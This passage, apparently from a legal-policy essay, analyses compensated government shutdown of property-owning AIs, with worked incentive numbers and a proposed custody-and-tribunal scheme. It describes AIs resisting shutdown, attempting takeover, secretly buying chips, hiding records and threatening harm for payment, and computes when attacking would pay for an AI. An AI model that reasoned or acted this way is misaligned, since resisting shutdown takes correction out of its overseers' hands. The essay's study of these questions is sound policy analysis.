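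They would set penalties by how much a breach helped the AI escape control, because many breaches would do no immediate harm. An AI that secretly bought $1 million of chips might have hurt nobody, but a $1 million fine would be far too small if the chips let it run where no one could stop it. Once an AI has property, a court can also set a penalty in proportion to the breach, instead of choosing between doing nothing and shutting the AI down.

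A state can grant these rights and still keep the power to shut down an AI in an emergency. Salib and Goldstein want humans to be able to make an AI worse off if it attacks, and argue that even an unreliable off-switch would help. They also expect that legal rights would not stop people from acting against AIs that tried to take over and failed.

### Consent or a price?

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Calabresi and Melamed drew the distinction that best describes a paid shutdown, between two ways the law can protect something after deciding who is entitled to it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it has to buy it from the owner, who can refuse any offer. Under a liability rule, someone can take or destroy it without the owner's consent by paying a price that a court or other public body sets, even if the owner thinks the price is too low.

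The same thing can be protected by a property rule against one party and a liability rule against another. In their example, a man called Taney owns a house. A property rule protects it from his neighbour Marshall, who can get it only by making an offer that Taney accepts. Only a liability rule protects it from the government, which can take it by eminent domain and pay what a court decides.

A compensated shutdown power is a liability rule. The state decides whether the AI runs and pays the owner the value of what it takes. A property rule would be unworkable in an emergency, because officials would have to negotiate with the AI or its developer while the danger grew, and either could demand an enormous sum or refuse.

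Calabresi and Melamed also describe inalienable entitlements, which the law doesn't let people sell even if they want to. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a similar entitlement for AIs. An AI would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and this ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. Taken literally, that would prevent a government from deleting the weights, however much compensation it paid. This might reassure the AI, but it would make a permanent shutdown very hard to carry out lawfully, and humans would be tempted to abandon this protection as soon as an AI frightened them.

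A liability rule can leave owners worse off, because the price ignores their personal attachment to the property. For that reason, an encyclopedia entry on takings published by FindLaw rejects the usual defence of eminent domain, that it stops owners from refusing a "reasonable" price. This objection is good against a government that simply wants a cheap office building, but much weaker against an emergency shutdown, where the government overrides the owner because people could die while it waits for an agreement.

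### What payment does to a government's motives

In an illustration with invented numbers, an AI holds assets worth 100. Halting it would do 60 of harm to the public, mostly because people would lose services they relied on, and would avert an expected harm of 40. On safety grounds alone the government shouldn't act, because the halt would do more harm than it averts.

If it can keep the assets without paying, however, it comes out 80 ahead:

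100 + 40 − 60 = 80

If it has to pay for the assets in full, it loses 20:

100 + 40 − 60 − 100 = −20

This is the same result as halting the AI and leaving its assets alone. Full payment therefore makes the AI's wealth irrelevant to the decision and removes the government's motive to enrich itself. The government can still have a safety reason to go ahead. If the expected harm is 90 instead of 40, a paid shutdown still gains 30.

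Partial payment may not be enough to remove the government's gain from the unjustified shutdown. If the government paid half the value of the assets, it would still gain 30, and it would have to pay more than 80 before that gain disappeared. The richer the AI, the larger the share of the assets' value the government would have to pay.

The calculation is different if officials destroy the property. Suppose the 100 is the value of the AI's weights, and officials delete them to avert the harm of 90. The government gets nothing it can use, so if it pays in full it loses 70:

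90 − 60 − 100 = −70

The bill for deletion would discourage officials from preventing a disaster, but that is a weaker reason not to pay than it first appears. Deletion destroys something worth 100 on top of the 60 it costs to halt the AI, so it makes sense only if it averts more than 160 in harm. If officials can avert the same harm by locking the weights away, they should do that instead. Having to pay for deletion gives the government a financial reason to look for secure storage first.

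This assumes that officials care about the public accounts, though as Levinson argued, they often care more about votes. Even so, a confiscated fortune is politically useful because ministers can spend it, and a duty to pay compensation removes that benefit.

### What payment does to an AI's motives

In the trading game, an AI that has completed 500 rounds and saved everything it earned has 1,500. The government now wants to shut it down for good. The AI ends with nothing if the government confiscates the savings, and with 1,500 if the government preserves them for a purpose the AI cares about. A successful attack would give it 5,000.

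Payment may therefore stop an AI that is unsure it can win, but not one that is sure. If a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing, attacking is better than accepting a paid shutdown only if the chance of success is above 30%, since 30% of 5,000 is 1,500. If the government will confiscate everything anyway, attacking is better at any chance of success.

Payment can also discourage an AI from resisting after humans have started the shutdown. In Salib and Goldstein's table, an AI that fights back at that point gets 1,000 and one that gives in gets nothing. An AI with 1,500 in protected savings does better by giving in. So does any AI that has traded for at least 334 rounds, but a newer one would have too little saved to make giving in worthwhile.

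What payment for past earnings can't replace is future trade. With another 1,167 rounds, the AI would have passed 5,000. A fair chance of starting again could therefore matter more to it than the money. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that reviewers will clear it, after which it could trade for another 2,000 rounds, worth 6,000. Accepting the halt is then worth 5,100 on average:

1,500 + 0.6 × 6,000 = 5,100

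That is slightly better than a successful attack, and most of it comes from the review.

The AI also has the least reason to trust the promise to pay in the case the promise is meant for, a permanent shutdown. In the model, humans respect an AI's property because they want to keep trading with it. Once they have shut it down permanently, they have no more trade to lose by taking its savings.

In *The case for AI property rights*, the blogger Guive asks why the other American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, when they could easily win a civil war. Guive's main answer is that everyone else would fear for their own property and the economy would collapse. Guive uses this argument to explain why AIs might leave human property alone, even if human labour became worthless to them. The argument also applies to governments. If officials confiscated one AI's lawful savings, other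 AIs might conclude that theirs were unsafe too.

That gives a government a reason to pay an AI it will never deal with again, if many other AIs are watching and still have something to offer. Guive accepts that the argument fails if a single AI quickly overtakes everyone else. It also does little for the first AI that a government shuts down, because there is no record yet of whether governments pay.

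### A paid shutdown, step by step

Most of the parts of a workable scheme already exist in laws about mines, bankrupt companies and condemned land. Suppose Congress has let AIs own money, and the freight-booking AI from the earlier example, which has $40 million in the bank, starts breaking into ports' computer systems.

The government first orders the companies that host the AI to stop running it. They have to comply at once, without waiting for a hearing, a payment or the end of a dispute about money.

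After an AI is switched off, engineers save its weights and current state, including its memory and unfinished tasks, and seal them in secure storage. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that this is the most important difference between an off-switch and a kill-switch. They consider the hardest case for a government, in which the law recognises some future AI as a natural person with a right to continued existence, though they don't think today's systems qualify. Even then, they argue, officials could suspend a dangerous AI, because preserving its weights and state restricts its liberty without ending its existence. The law already allows quarantine and pre-trial detention on similar grounds.

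Storing the weights needn't be ruinously expensive. Alexander and Simon point out that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Security may cost more than storage, since a sealed copy of a dangerous model is worth stealing. Officials could still delete the weights if they proved to the reviewers that no storage was safe enough.

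An independent custodian, such as a bank appointed by a court, takes control of the $40 million on the day of the halt. It cancels the AI's access to the accounts so a surviving copy can't empty them. It also pays the AI's ordinary debts. If the AI owes truckers and shipping companies $6 million, the custodian pays them and holds the remaining $34 million. This avoids the Portuguese problem, because people who trade with other AIs can see that a shutdown won't leave them unpaid.

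Reviewers hear the case within days, as the law requires when a federal inspector closes a strip mine. Alexander and Simon suggest that each AI name a human or AI agent in advance to represent it while it is off, and that the government keep a register of these agents. They would also have a panel regularly review each suspension. The government would have to justify keeping the AI off, and might have to show that no new safety technique would fix the problem. Without such reviews, a suspension could last so long that it amounted to deletion.

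If the reviewers find that a hacker using stolen passwords committed the break-ins, the AI starts again and gets its money back with interest. The law could add a fixed sum for each day of a mistaken halt. The Constitution probably wouldn't require this payment for a short halt, but the payment would give the agency a reason to correct its mistakes quickly.

If the AI stays off for good, someone has to value what the government has taken. The $34 million is already money, so only weights that the government uses or deletes need valuing. An independent tribunal should do this, rather than the agency that ordered the shutdown. The government could deposit the amount it estimates it owes with the tribunal at the start, as it does with a court when it takes land quickly, so the owner needn't wait until the dispute ends to be paid anything.

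The money then goes to a recipient that the AI or its developer named when the AI was registered. The recipient could be a charity, a trust for a particular purpose or, when the payment is for weights that the developer owns, the developer. Because the recipient is named in advance, no court has to guess what a switched-off AI would have wanted or choose between copies that all claim to be its heir.

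The last step is to reduce the payment for fault, as some governments do when a farmer has ignored the rules on animal disease. Forfeiture first removes any money the AI made from crime. Breaches of the duties Salib and Goldstein describe, such as hiding records or buying chips in secret, would be further reasons for a reduction. If the break-ins were real and the AI had concealed two earlier ones, the tribunal might withhold a quarter of the $34 million, leaving the recipient $25.5 million. The other $8.5 million should go to the ports the AI harmed and not to the Treasury, because otherwise every finding of fault would save the government money.

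### Where the scheme could fail

#### Money is useless to a deleted AI

That isn't true of every AI. A trustee may be able to spend the money on the AI's goals, as with the AI that wanted to fund research into a disease. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. Its savings could pay for computers running an ordinary prime-finding program, so it would have reason to prefer payment to confiscation.

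An AI that cares mainly about continuing to run would have to rely on the preserved weights and an honest review. If the government has already decided never to run it again, the scheme offers it little. The remaining reasons to pay are to keep the government honest and to reassure other AIs.

#### The payment could fund a dangerous AI

The custodian holds the money until the review is over, so a surviving copy can't get it before then. After that, a trustee loyal to the AI might try to rebuild it, so the law could bar recipients from spending the money on running the halted model or a copy of it.

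Such limits make the payment less valuable to the AI. If officials could veto every use they disliked, the AI would have little more than it would after a confiscation. A fair test is whether a law-abiding AI would have been free to spend its money the same way. This would allow it to pay for cancer research or prime numbers, but not to buy weapons or a secret data centre. Some risk would remain, because a charity that receives $25 million for research could move $25 million of its own from research to something else.

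#### An AI could provoke a shutdown to get paid

If the government pays for an AI's weights when it seizes them, the owner may profit from provoking a seizure. Returning the AI's savings doesn't create this incentive, because the AI already had that money. Suppose an ageing model would earn another $200 million before it became obsolete, but a tribunal is likely to value it at $600 million. Its owner could make $400 million by getting the government to take it. To provoke a seizure, the developer could train the model to look dangerous in tests.

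The best protection against owners who make a model look dangerous to get compensation is to pay nothing for weights if the owner deliberately created the danger, and to value weights by what the model was earning before the trouble began. Neither rule is perfect, because it is hard to prove that someone made a model look dangerous on purpose. The government could reduce the temptation further by keeping the weights sealed and returning them if the danger passes. It would then have to buy them only if it used or deleted them.

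An AI might also threaten to cause harm unless it is paid. The scheme shouldn't cover such threats, because the government would owe only the value of the lawful property it took, not a payment for good behaviour. An AI that made such a threat would probably also lose some of its savings because it was at fault.

#### The state would judge its own debt

The government would decide that the AI was dangerous, value what it took and allege the faults that reduce the compensation it owes, and each of these decisions could save it money. An independent tribunal would partly address this conflict of interest, especially if the government had to prove both the danger and the fault. Holding the $34 million in separate custody would also help, because it would keep the treasury from spending the money while the case continues.

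Legislatures are harder to restrain. Congress couldn't copy Parliament's response to *Burmah Oil* and cancel compensation that the Constitution requires, but much of this scheme goes beyond what the Constitution requires. Congress could repeal the daily payment for mistaken halts, at least for future cases. It could also repeal the law that let AIs own property, although AIs that already had savings would then have a strong argument that Congress had taken those savings.

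A compensation fund set up in advance would be harder to cancel than a promise to pay. For each large model they run, developers could pay a small levy into a fund with independent trustees. When the government deleted a set of weights, the trustees would pay the tribunal's award from the fund. But officials would have less financial reason to avoid deletion if they could use other people's money. The state could therefore require the agency that ordered a deletion to repay part of the award from its own budget, and all of it if reviewers found that the agency had no good reason to act.
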